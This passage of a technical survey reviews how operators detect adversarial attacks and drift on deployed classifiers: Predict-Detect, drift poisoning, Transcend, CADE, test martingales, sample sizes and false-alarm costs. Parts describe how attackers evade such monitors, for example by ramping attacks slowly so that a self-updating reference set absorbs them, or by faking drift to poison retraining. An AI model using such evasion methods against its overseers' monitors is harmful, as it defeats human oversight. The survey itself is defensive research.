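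The alarm goes off much faster when more of the traffic is malicious. Suppose N is 500 and the models normally disagree on 5% of inputs, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, so the alarm threshold is 8%. If half of the traffic becomes attacks on which the models always disagree, the average should pass 8% after about 33 inputs. If attacks make up 5% of the traffic, it takes about 500 inputs. At 2%, the average levels off near 7%, so only a chance fluctuation would set off the alarm.

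Sethi and Kantardzic tested the system on artificial data, mouse movements of people and bots, phishing web pages, and handwritten zeros and eights. They simulated the attacks because existing datasets can't contain attacks that depend on the deployed model. Each stream had 20,000 inputs, half of them malicious. The simulated attackers began probing the model at input 1,000 and attacking it at input 10,000, after discarding any attacks they were unsure of.

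The table gives average accuracy over the whole stream. MD3, an earlier method by the same researchers, raises an alarm when more inputs than usual fall where the classifier is uncertain. The last column shows an ideal case in which the true label for every input arrives immediately.

| Data | No retraining | MD3 | Predict-Detect | Every input labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 74.2% | 74.2% | 93.7% | 95.7% |
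| Mouse movements | 74.3% | 73.9% | 96.5% | 97.7% |
| Phishing pages | 68.9% | 68.5% | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| Zeros and eights | 71.9% | 71.7% | 92.9% | 95.6% |

Predict-Detect detected the attack in all four streams and needed labels for only 2.5% of the inputs. MD3 never raised an alarm, because the attackers had deliberately avoided the uncertain region. Any score that relies on attacked inputs lying close to a decision boundary could fail in the same way.

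In longer streams with five attacks each, Predict-Detect retrained after every attack and stayed within two percentage points of the ideal case on average, using labels for 5% of the inputs. This version splits the features again at each retraining. A version that keeps the original split used labels for 6%, because it raised more false alarms, and was slightly less accurate. Sethi and Kantardzic report that the share of inputs needing labels averaged under 6% across their experiments. However, a new split moves some of the secret features into the prediction model, where a patient attacker can study them.

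The operator can hide fewer than half of the features. Accuracy was about the same or slightly better with 10% or 25% hidden, although hiding only 10% caused extra false alarms on two of the four datasets. The method does require redundancy, since each group of features has to be good enough for a decent classifier. A biometric login that checks both a face and a fingerprint would suit it well.

Most real services receive far less malicious traffic than these streams contained, which makes both detection and retraining harder. If only 5% of inputs are malicious, a random sample for labelling will contain few attacks. Sethi and Kantardzic tried reserving up to half of the labels for inputs on which the two models disagreed. On the artificial data, with labels for 5% of the inputs collected after the alarm, this raised the malicious share of the labelled sample from 4% to 48% and the F1 from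 0.66 to 0.84.

The main reason for doubt is that the researchers simulated the attackers, which learned only from the prediction model's answers. An attacker with plenty of legitimate and malicious examples could train a model on them to work out which other features matter. Informed attackers would certainly try this, but the paper doesn't test it. Disagreement also doesn't prove intent, because a harmless change in how two features vary together could increase it too. Labelling before retraining at least shows whether the change did any harm.

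### False data that imitates drift

If a system retrains when its data change, an attacker can deliberately trigger that retraining. Poisoning usually means tampering with training data before a model is released, but if live inputs later become training data, attackers can keep poisoning the model after release. In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020; journal version 2022), Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish two forms of poisoning. An attacker can insert individual false examples, such as inputs with the wrong label, or a "false concept", a group of examples consistent enough to pass for a genuine new pattern.

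A false concept can make the model adapt to a change that never happened. It can also hide a real change if the false data resemble an earlier pattern. Individual false examples are less dangerous. They shouldn't set off a false drift alarm, but they can slow or distort the model's adaptation to a real change. They also take up labelling time, even when people recognise them as false. Predict-Detect is partly protected because its operator supplies the labels, but an attacker could still cause alarms and use up the labelling budget. An attacker could also manipulate a reference set that the operator refreshes from live traffic in the same way.

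Korycki and Krawczyk built a drift detector meant to follow real changes and ignore faked ones. It uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns the typical combinations of feature values and labels and can reconstruct an example from them. The software processes labelled examples in groups of 25 to 100:

1. The network reconstructs each example's features and label, and the software averages the reconstruction errors over the group.
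2. The software fits a trend line to the average errors of recent groups.
3. A statistical test checks whether the previous trend helps to predict the new one. If it doesn't, the software signals drift.
4. The network learns from the new group, so that its idea of normal data stays current.

An attacker could corrupt the last step, so it has two protections. One reduces the influence of examples that differ sharply from the rest of their group. The other uses a model of noise to identify individual input values that may be corrupted, and excludes them from learning.

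None of this reveals who sent the data or why. The detector separates real from faked drift on the assumption that real change becomes more common over time, while false data arrive in bursts and make up a small part of the stream. That is plausible for quick sabotage, but an attacker who increased the false data slowly over several months would produce something much closer to the pattern expected of real drift.

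Korycki and Krawczyk paired the same classifier with their detector and with five established ones, then tested them on six artificial data streams and six real ones, which included network intrusions and botnet traffic. They either gave 5% to 25% of the examples a random wrong label or inserted 10 to 100 false concepts of 250 examples each. With their detector, accuracy did not fall sharply even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With the others, accuracy often approached that of random guessing, and it fell below that level with the largest numbers of false concepts.

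Their summary figures are harder to use. Their measure, the relative loss of robustness, has a formula in which lower values are better, but the paper treats higher values as better. On the botnet traffic with wrong labels, for example, it reports 0.95 for the new detector and 0.87 for the best of the others. The printed formula can't produce either number, because with five levels of poisoning and equal weights its result never exceeds 0.2. The tables must show something else, perhaps the share of accuracy retained. The accuracy curves are more reliable evidence, and they also favour the new detector.

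If higher is better, the protections account for most of the gain. On botnet traffic with false concepts, the network scored 0.64 without protections and 0.83 with both. Reducing the influence of unusual examples helped more against wrong labels, and the noise model helped more against false concepts. The detector also ranked first on all 12 streams when only 5% to 30% of the examples had labels.

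These attacks were fairly crude. The wrong labels were random, like a careless annotator's mistakes, and the false concepts came from standard data generators. No attacker in the experiments knew how the detector worked or tailored false data to it, so the results are better evidence that the detector can handle a lot of bad data than that it can resist a clever opponent.

### Transcend and conformal p-values

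Malware gives a better idea of how real attackers change over the years. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) trained a classifier on Android apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next four years, using about 233,000 harmless apps and 26,000 malicious ones in total. The classifier became worse than random guessing in under a year, and the evidence suggested that changes in the malicious apps were the main cause.

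Security researchers call all such change "concept drift", regardless of which distribution has changed. Only some of this drift is deliberate in the sense used here. Malware authors change their programs to avoid detection, but a new program may look unfamiliar simply because it steals something new.

Jordaney and colleagues proposed a way to catch unfamiliar programs in 2017, in a system called Transcend. It checks each prediction with a conformal p-value, which measures how well an input fits the class that the classifier has chosen for it. The software first calculates a nonconformity score, α, for how unlike the other members of the class the input is. For a simple linear classifier, this can be how close the input lies to the decision boundary. The p-value is then

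p = (number of known class members with a score of at least α) / (number of known class members).

Suppose the classifier labels a new app malicious, and the software has scores for 200 known malicious apps. If 6 of them are at least as unusual as the new one, p is 0.03. Each class has its own threshold, and if p is below the one for malicious apps, the system withholds the prediction and sends the app to an analyst.

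The classifier's own probabilities are less suitable for this because they have to add up to 1. An app unlike anything the classifier has seen may still get a probability of 0.95 for "harmless" because it resembles malware even less. A p-value compares the app with members of one class, so an unfamiliar app can get a low value for every class. But the quality of the comparison depends on α. If α measures only closeness to the boundary, a malicious app that lands deep on the harmless side will look like an ordinary harmless app.

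The original Transcend was too slow for large datasets because it retrained the classifier once for each training example. Barbero and colleagues estimated that this would have taken 1.9 years of processor time on their data. Their successor, Transcendent, takes far less time. One version sets aside part of the training data to calculate p-values and took 11.5 hours. Another divides the data into ten parts, trains ten classifiers, and accepts a prediction if it passes the check for most of them.

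The table gives the F1 for detecting malicious apps, averaged over the four test years.

| Check | All apps, no rejection | Accepted apps | Rejected apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-values, one calibration set | 0.440 | 0.762 | 0.000 |
| P-values, vote of ten | 0.483 | 0.950 | 0.064 |
| Classifier's probabilities, vote of ten | 0.455 | 0.532 | 0.410 |

An F1 of zero for the rejected apps means that the classifier would have missed every malicious app among them, so it was worth having analysts review them. The rejected apps averaged about 26 a day, and the number rose over the years, though the dataset was much smaller than the traffic of a large app store. Barbero and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an average company can produce 80 labels a day. Rejecting apps by the classifier's probabilities instead was barely better than rejecting none.

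The original Transcend results now look too optimistic. Jordaney and colleagues simulated drift by training on one collection of Android apps, Drebin, and testing on another, Marvin. Barbero and colleagues compared the malicious apps' features and found a KL divergence of about 697 between the two collections, against an average of 190 for the gradual change in their own data. Such a large difference is easier to detect than the drift an operator would normally face.

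### CADE and distance in a learned space

CADE, from 2021, works on the distance between an input and the known classes. This is also how the Mahalanobis score for images works, but Yang, Guo and colleagues, in *CADE*, first train an autoencoder to produce a space in which distance is informative. Besides reconstructing its inputs, the autoencoder has to reduce

(1 − y) × d² + y × max(0, m − d)²

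for pairs of training examples. Here d is the distance between the two encoded examples, and y is 0 if they belong to the same class and 1 if they don't. The left term pulls members of a class together. The right one pushes different classes apart until they are a distance m from each other.

For a new input at distance dᵢ from the centre of class i, the score is

Aᵢ = |dᵢ − median distance of class i| / MADᵢ,

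where MADᵢ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much the distances within the class vary. CADE takes the lowest score over all the classes and flags the input if it exceeds 3.5. If members of the nearest family typically lie 2.0 from its centre and the MAD is 0.5, an input at a distance of 5.0 scores 6.0, and CADE flags it as new. The absolute value has an odd effect. An input exactly at the centre scores 4.0, so CADE could flag that too, although nothing could be closer to the family's average.

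Yang and colleagues tested CADE on eight families of Android malware, leaving out one family at a time and treating it as new. The average F1 for finding the new family was 0.96, compared with 0.80 for Transcend and 0.72 for an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct its input. On network intrusions, the figures were 0.96, 0.65 and 0.74. They also tested CADE on 20,613 Windows malware samples from a security company. With ten known families in the training data and 160 unknown ones in the test, CADE reached an F1 of 0.95 and found samples from 153 of the unknown families. With 15 known families, its F1 fell to 0.87, mainly because new variants of known families also looked unfamiliar.

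Barbero and colleagues object that the comparison was unfair to Transcend because it used an arbitrary nonconformity score and left out Transcend's thresholds. The two methods could also be combined, with CADE's learned distance serving as a better nonconformity score.

CADE's evaluation also covered new families more thoroughly than gradual change in old ones. Yang and colleagues tested gradual change only briefly, using a classifier whose F1 had dropped to 0.70 on newer apps. Retraining with 150 apps chosen by CADE raised F1 to 0.92, while 150 chosen by Transcend raised it to 0.76. But the older apps came from Drebin and the newer ones from Marvin, the same pairing that had made drift too easy to detect in the original Transcend study.

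### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

More recent results are much less impressive. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) measured how much a malware classifier improves when it may withhold some predictions. Using CADE's score to choose which to withhold raised the F1 from 26.9% to 28.2%, from 31.2% to 33.4% and from 34.4% to 37.0% in three settings. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.96 from 2021, which measured success at finding unknown families, but an operator probably cares more about the newer measure because it shows how well the classifier performs on the predictions it keeps.

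Both methods are still standard baselines. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (November 2026) lists Transcend, Transcendent and CADE among the main approaches to malware drift. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) notes that late labels are still a problem for malware too.

When attackers try to evade both the classifier and the drift detector, stronger tampering can make a sample easier for a detector such as CADE to catch, as Yang, Lie and Papernot found in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026).

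CADE and Transcend test one sample at a time, but their scores could also be used in a batch test. Barbero and colleagues advise operators to treat a rising rejection rate as a sign that the model is getting out of date. A KS test on the scores would give that check a known false-alarm rate. Suppose a threshold rejects 15% of ordinary apps and 80% of those from a new family. With 1,000 apps in the reference set and 1,000 in the batch, the test raises an alarm at a gap of about 0.061, which the new family would produce once it made up roughly 9% of the batch. The overall rejection rate would then have risen only from 15% to 21%, which an analyst looking at the daily figures could easily attribute to chance.

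## What does it take to monitor a live model this way?

In the malware example, a new family had to make up about 9% of a batch before the KS test raised an alarm. Attacks probably make up a much smaller share of most services' traffic, and operators have to repeat the test for months or years. Both conditions affect how much traffic, computing and staff time a monitor needs.

### Sample sizes for rare attacks

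Suppose that 5% of normal inputs and every attacked input score above some threshold. If a share f of the batch is attacked, the expected gap at that threshold is 0.95 × f. With n inputs in both the reference set and the batch, this gap reaches the KS test's critical value when

n = 2 × (1.358 / (0.95 × f))².

| Attacked share | Inputs needed in each sample | Attacked inputs in the batch |
|---|---|---|
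| 10% | 410 | 41 |
| 1% | 41,000 | 410 |
| 0.1% | 4.1 million | 4,100 |

At these sizes, the chance of an alarm is roughly 50%. For a 90% chance, the operator needs about 670 inputs in each sample if attacks make up 10% of traffic, and about 60,000 if they make up 1%. At 1%, a service with 10,000 inputs a day takes about four days to collect 41,000, and receives about 410 attacks in that time. At 0.1%, collecting a large enough sample takes more than a year.

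An operator who fixes the threshold in advance can do much better than the KS test by comparing only the share of inputs above it. The KS test's critical value has to allow for chance gaps between the samples in the middle of the distribution, where they are largest. Chance gaps are less than half as large at a threshold that only 5% of inputs exceed. A one-sided test of that share has a 50% chance of detecting a 1% attack with about 3,100 inputs in each sample. However, it ignores attacks that score just below the threshold.

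### Base rates and single flags

Flagging single inputs avoids the wait, but most flags will be false if attacks are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 daily inputs are attacks, and the detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 5% of normal inputs. It flags 90 attacks and 495 normal inputs a day, so only about 15% of the flags are correct. A person would need almost five hours to check all 585 at 30 seconds each. If 0.1% of inputs are attacks, fewer than 2% of the flags are correct.

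Zhou and colleagues conclude that detecting rare attacks reliably requires a false-alarm rate well below the share of inputs that are attacks. This is hard to achieve because the operator needs scores for far more than 10,000 normal inputs to find a threshold that only one in 10,000 exceeds. The stricter threshold will also miss more attacks.

### Repeating the test

If an operator runs 24 independent batch tests in a day at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. Tests that share a reference set aren't quite independent, so an unrepresentative reference set can cause a run of false alarms.

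The Bonferroni correction can limit the risk of a false alarm, but only for a fixed period. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year of hourly tests below 5%, the operator divides 0.05 by 8,760. This is practical for the KS test, where the required sample for a 10% attack rises from 410 to about 1,400. A permutation test such as USAD would need at least 175,000 shuffles per batch, because with fewer it can't produce a small enough p-value.

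### Betting against normality

A test martingale has no such time limit. It works like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the data have changed. Before each input arrives, the software chooses a bet that would at best break even on average if nothing had changed. The input's conformal p-value, here the share of reference scores at least as high as its own, then decides the outcome. If the wealth before input t is M_(t−1) and the bet pays b(p_t), the new wealth is

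M_t = M_(t−1) × b(p_t).

If nothing has changed, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α (Ville's inequality, 1939). For α = 0.05, the alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 20. The operator can check after every input, forever, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is still at most 5%.

For example, a bet could multiply the wealth by 1.19 if p is at most 0.05 and by 0.99 otherwise. On normal data the average factor is 0.05 × 1.19 + 0.95 × 0.99 = 1, so the bet is fair. If 1% of inputs are attacks with p-values below 0.05, the wealth typically grows by 0.09% per input and reaches 20 after about 3,300 inputs. A single test of the share above the threshold needs a similar number, 3,100.

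Attacks that start late take longer to detect. On normal data this gambler's wealth typically shrinks by about 0.085% per input, so after 10,000 normal inputs about 0.0002 of it is left. The same attack would then need about 12,800 inputs to raise an alarm. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, measured this effect in an earlier martingale, whose median detection delay grew about ninefold when the change came after 4,000 normal observations.

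Their solution divides the initial wealth among many gamblers, who each start betting at a different time and hold cash until then, so the gambler who starts just after the change has lost nothing. The detection delay now grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change, and they prove that no method with the same guarantee can avoid this growth. On artificial data and corrupted ImageNet photographs, their method detected changes that came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal observations two to five times faster than earlier martingales did.

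Errors in the reference set are a more serious problem for rare attacks. Suppose the reference set has 1,000 scores, and 5% of them exceed the threshold. By bad luck, the true share among normal inputs could be 5.95%, which would look exactly like a 1% attack. An error at least that large in this direction happens about one time in twelve. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a charge on every bet, taken from the earlier martingale, that covers the likely error. In its simplest form, the charge is proportional to

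√(ln(2/δ) / (2n)),

where n is the size of the reference set and δ is the accepted chance that the error is larger than this. With 10,000 reference scores and δ = 0.05, the result is 0.0136.

Their bets are on a score's rank, which is the share of reference scores at or below it and averages 0.5 for normal inputs. If 1% of inputs are malicious and score in the top 5%, that average rises by less than 0.005. The charge is larger than the gain, so the wealth tends to shrink however long the attack lasts. Detecting this attack would take more than 80,000 reference scores, while detecting a 10% attack would take about 820. The total chance of a false alarm is α + (1 − α) × δ, which is higher than α. If α and δ are both 5%, it is 9.75%.

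*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) uses exact probabilities instead of a penalty. The n reference scores divide the range of possible scores into n + 1 intervals. If c of the t normal scores so far fell into one interval, the next normal score falls there with probability (c + 1) / (n + t + 1). With 99 reference scores, the top interval starts with a probability of 1%. If 5 of the first 50 new scores land there, the probability rises to 4%, because the interval may be wider than expected. The bets use these updated probabilities. The false-alarm bound holds for any betting rule chosen in advance, so the choice of rule affects only the power to detect a change.

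### An emergency brake in simulation

*Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression* (Cai, Li and Koutsoukos, 2020) used a martingale to detect attacks on a simulated car's emergency brake. A neural network estimated the distance to a stopped car from each camera frame, and a controller used the estimates to brake from speeds between 90 and 100 km/h. The attack, a version of the fast gradient sign method, made the network overestimate the distance. In one run the error reached almost 20 metres and the car crashed.

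For every frame, the detector's autoencoder generates several reconstructions that differ at random. The pixel error of each reconstruction gives a conformal p-value, and the software combines the N p-values as

M = ∫₀¹ Π ε × pᵢ^(ε − 1) dε.

Each value of ε is a different bet. At ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5, and a p-value of 1 halves it. The integral averages over all the bets, so there is no need to choose ε. M covers only one frame, so the detector also keeps a running total. For each frame, it adds log M and subtracts a constant, setting the total to zero if it would go negative. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold.

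Cai and colleagues ran 100 normal and 100 attacked simulations for each of six settings, with no false alarms and no missed attacks. The average detection delay ranged from 1 to 9 frames, or less than half a second.

Ville's inequality doesn't bound the false-alarm rate here, because the running total is not a martingale. The p-values for one frame all come from the same image, so unusual glare could make them all low at once. 100 runs without a false alarm are still consistent with a true rate of 3% per run. If a run lasts about 7 seconds, as in one of the paper's examples, that could mean about 15 false alarms per hour of driving. The attacks tested also took no account of the detector, so the result doesn't apply to attackers who know about it.

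### Keeping attacks out of the reference set

Standard conformal martingales rank each new score among all the scores seen so far. After an attack begins, its scores become part of the comparison and make later attacks look normal. A reference set that the software updates from live traffic has the same weakness.

Alibi Detect offers two rules for updating the reference set. One keeps the last N inputs, and the other, reservoir sampling, gives every input seen so far the same chance of being in the set. In the library's CIFAR-10 demonstration of reservoir sampling, a sample with changed class proportions raised an alarm, but another sample from the same source did not, because the reference set by then contained enough of the new data.

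An attacker could exploit this by increasing the attack gradually. Suppose the reference set is always the previous batch of 5,000 inputs, and the attacker raises the attacked share by one percentage point per batch. With the score assumed earlier, the expected gap between consecutive batches is only 0.0095, well below the 0.027 required for the KS test to raise an alarm. After 20 batches, a fifth of the traffic is attacked, and any alarms so far were probably due to chance. With a fixed reference set, the expected gap would have passed 0.027 in the third batch.

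A fixed reference set also goes out of date. The operator has to recompute its scores whenever the classifier or the autoencoder changes, and collect new inputs after a harmless but lasting change, such as a new scanner. It is safest to take these inputs from traffic that people have checked, after a delay long enough for complaints and late labels to reveal attacks. Keeping the old set as well lets the operator look for slow changes that each refresh would hide. *WATCH* (2025) instead describes a monitor, built on weighted conformal martingales, that adapts to changing data during use. Adaptation suits harmless drift, but an attacker might be able to exploit it in the same way as an updated reference set.

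### False alarms on production data

Real traffic varies more than the test sets in most experiments. Pullu and colleagues ran five drift tests on a dataset of about 137.5 million rows that feeds Trendyol's recommendation system. They divided it into 50 consecutive blocks and injected artificial drift by changing an invented label in some blocks. There was no attacker, so the results show how ordinary drift tests perform on real data. The table gives averages over eight scenarios.

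| Test | Alarms in blocks without injected drift | Alarms in blocks with injected drift | Time per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS on each column | 100% | 100% | 0.07 s |
| KS on random projections | 100% | 100% | 0.63 s |
| MMD | 98.4% | 100% | 36.2 s |
| Sliced Wasserstein distance | 10.0% | 48.2% | 5.5 s |
| MMD with random features | 3.2% | 40.2% | 2.7 s |

The sliced Wasserstein distance compares the samples along many random directions. Random features approximate MMD in time proportional to the number of rows instead of its square.

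Three of the five tests were useless as alarms. Pullu and colleagues attribute the failure of the per-column KS test to two columns of identification numbers, combined with uneven sampling. The test compared the first 10,000 rows of a reference table with the first 20,000 rows of each block. In the identification columns, the KS statistic was about 0.20 whether or not there was drift. With 11 columns, a statistic of about 0.021 was enough for an alarm, so the test raised one for every block. Pullu and colleagues have not yet tested whether the identification numbers or the sampling matters more.

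MMD with random features had the fewest false alarms partly because its threshold came from 29 blocks without injected drift. It detected 80.4% of the affected blocks when the injection changed 5% to 10% of all labels, but none when the injection changed less than 0.6%.

An adversarial score reduces each input to one number, so columns of identification numbers can't dominate the test in the same way. Uneven sampling could still distort the result, for example if the reference set contained only night-time photographs. The operator should therefore use the same sampling method for both sets and try the monitor on several weeks of normal traffic before relying on its nominal false-alarm rate.

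Monitoring language models has a similar problem. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, the KS monitor's false-alarm rate was 5.4 times as high on mixed traffic unless its thresholds were recalibrated on representative traffic. On normal test streams, a martingale raised false alarms in at most 1% of cases, compared with 2% to 9.5% for the KS monitor. The martingale's 1% bound was measured rather than proved, so it may not hold for longer streams.

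### Computing cost

A KS test on stored scores only requires sorting them, so nearly all the computation goes into producing the scores. The autoencoder score needs only one extra classifier pass per input, whereas USAD's instability statistic needs one for every noisy copy, which makes it the most compute-intensive part of USAD.

Zhou and colleagues measured the instability statistic with 10 inputs in the batch and 100 in the reference set. With 100 noisy copies per input, a test took 0.374 seconds. Using 200 copies raised the time to 0.643 seconds without improving power. Using 50 lowered it to 0.239 seconds but reduced power from 0.50 to 0.35.

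At 0.374 seconds per test, a service with 10,000 inputs a day could check them all in batches of ten with about six minutes of computing. A service with 10 million inputs a day would need 104 hours of computing for each day's traffic, so it would have to run at least five machines or test only a sample. Using the spread statistic alone is much faster, at 0.016 seconds for a test with 50 inputs in each set.

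### Responding to an alarm

Where the detector runs determines whether it can protect the current user. In a deployment demonstration by Seldon, the serving software sends copies of requests to the detectors, and the drift detector tests them in batches of 5,000. The detectors run separately from the classifier, so they don't slow it down. But to correct an answer before the user sees it, the detector has to sit between the classifier and the user, which adds its running time to every request.

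Automatic correction is the fastest response and needs no staff, but it can make things worse if informed attackers have targeted the reconstruction. Human review is more reliable but costs more. An operator could reduce that cost by reviewing individual flags only after a batch alarm. On days without an attack, this would usually avoid checking about 500 false flags.

A slower detector can also filter the flags before a person looks at them. EPS-AD, the detector based on a diffusion model, would take about 23 minutes to check 585 ImageNet photographs. If it also caught 90% of attacks and flagged 5% of normal inputs, and its errors were unrelated to the original detector's, it would leave 81 attacks and about 25 normal inputs. About 77% of the remaining flags would be correct, and a person could check them in less than an hour. In practice, both detectors would probably misclassify some of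 the same inputs, so the improvement would be smaller.

If the attacks continue, the operator may have to retrain the model. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested this response on classifiers for toxic comments. Its system monitors seven quantities, including changes in wording, the classifier's uncertainty and missed toxic comments as a share of all comments. If any quantity exceeds its threshold, the system retrains a small part of the model on selected recent comments. Most of these are ones the classifier is likely to get wrong, and the rest are ones it is unsure about.

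Retraining raised the share of toxic comments caught from 84.5% to 87.8% on newer comments from the same collection, and from 71.1% to 85.2% on a collection of deliberately difficult examples. Xin and colleagues used stored comments that already had labels, but a live service would have to label the selected comments before retraining. During an attack, people should check those labels, because false ones could poison the new model.

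### Software and field evidence

Version 0.13.0 of Alibi Detect is dated 11 December 2025. Seldon calls the library "source-available", which means that anyone can read the code but may not have the rights that an open-source licence gives, so a company would need to check the terms before using it in a commercial service. Seldon lists the autoencoder score for tabular data and images only, but lists the distillation score for text and time series too, so an operator with a text classifier would have to start with the distillation score.

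Adversarial-score monitors have much more software support than evidence from live use. Seldon's deployment demonstration uses CIFAR-10 photographs, the language-model monitor ran on constructed test streams, and the drift in Trendyol's table was artificial. None of these works measured how often an adversarial-score monitor catches real attackers on a live service, or how many false alarms the service's staff have to handle.
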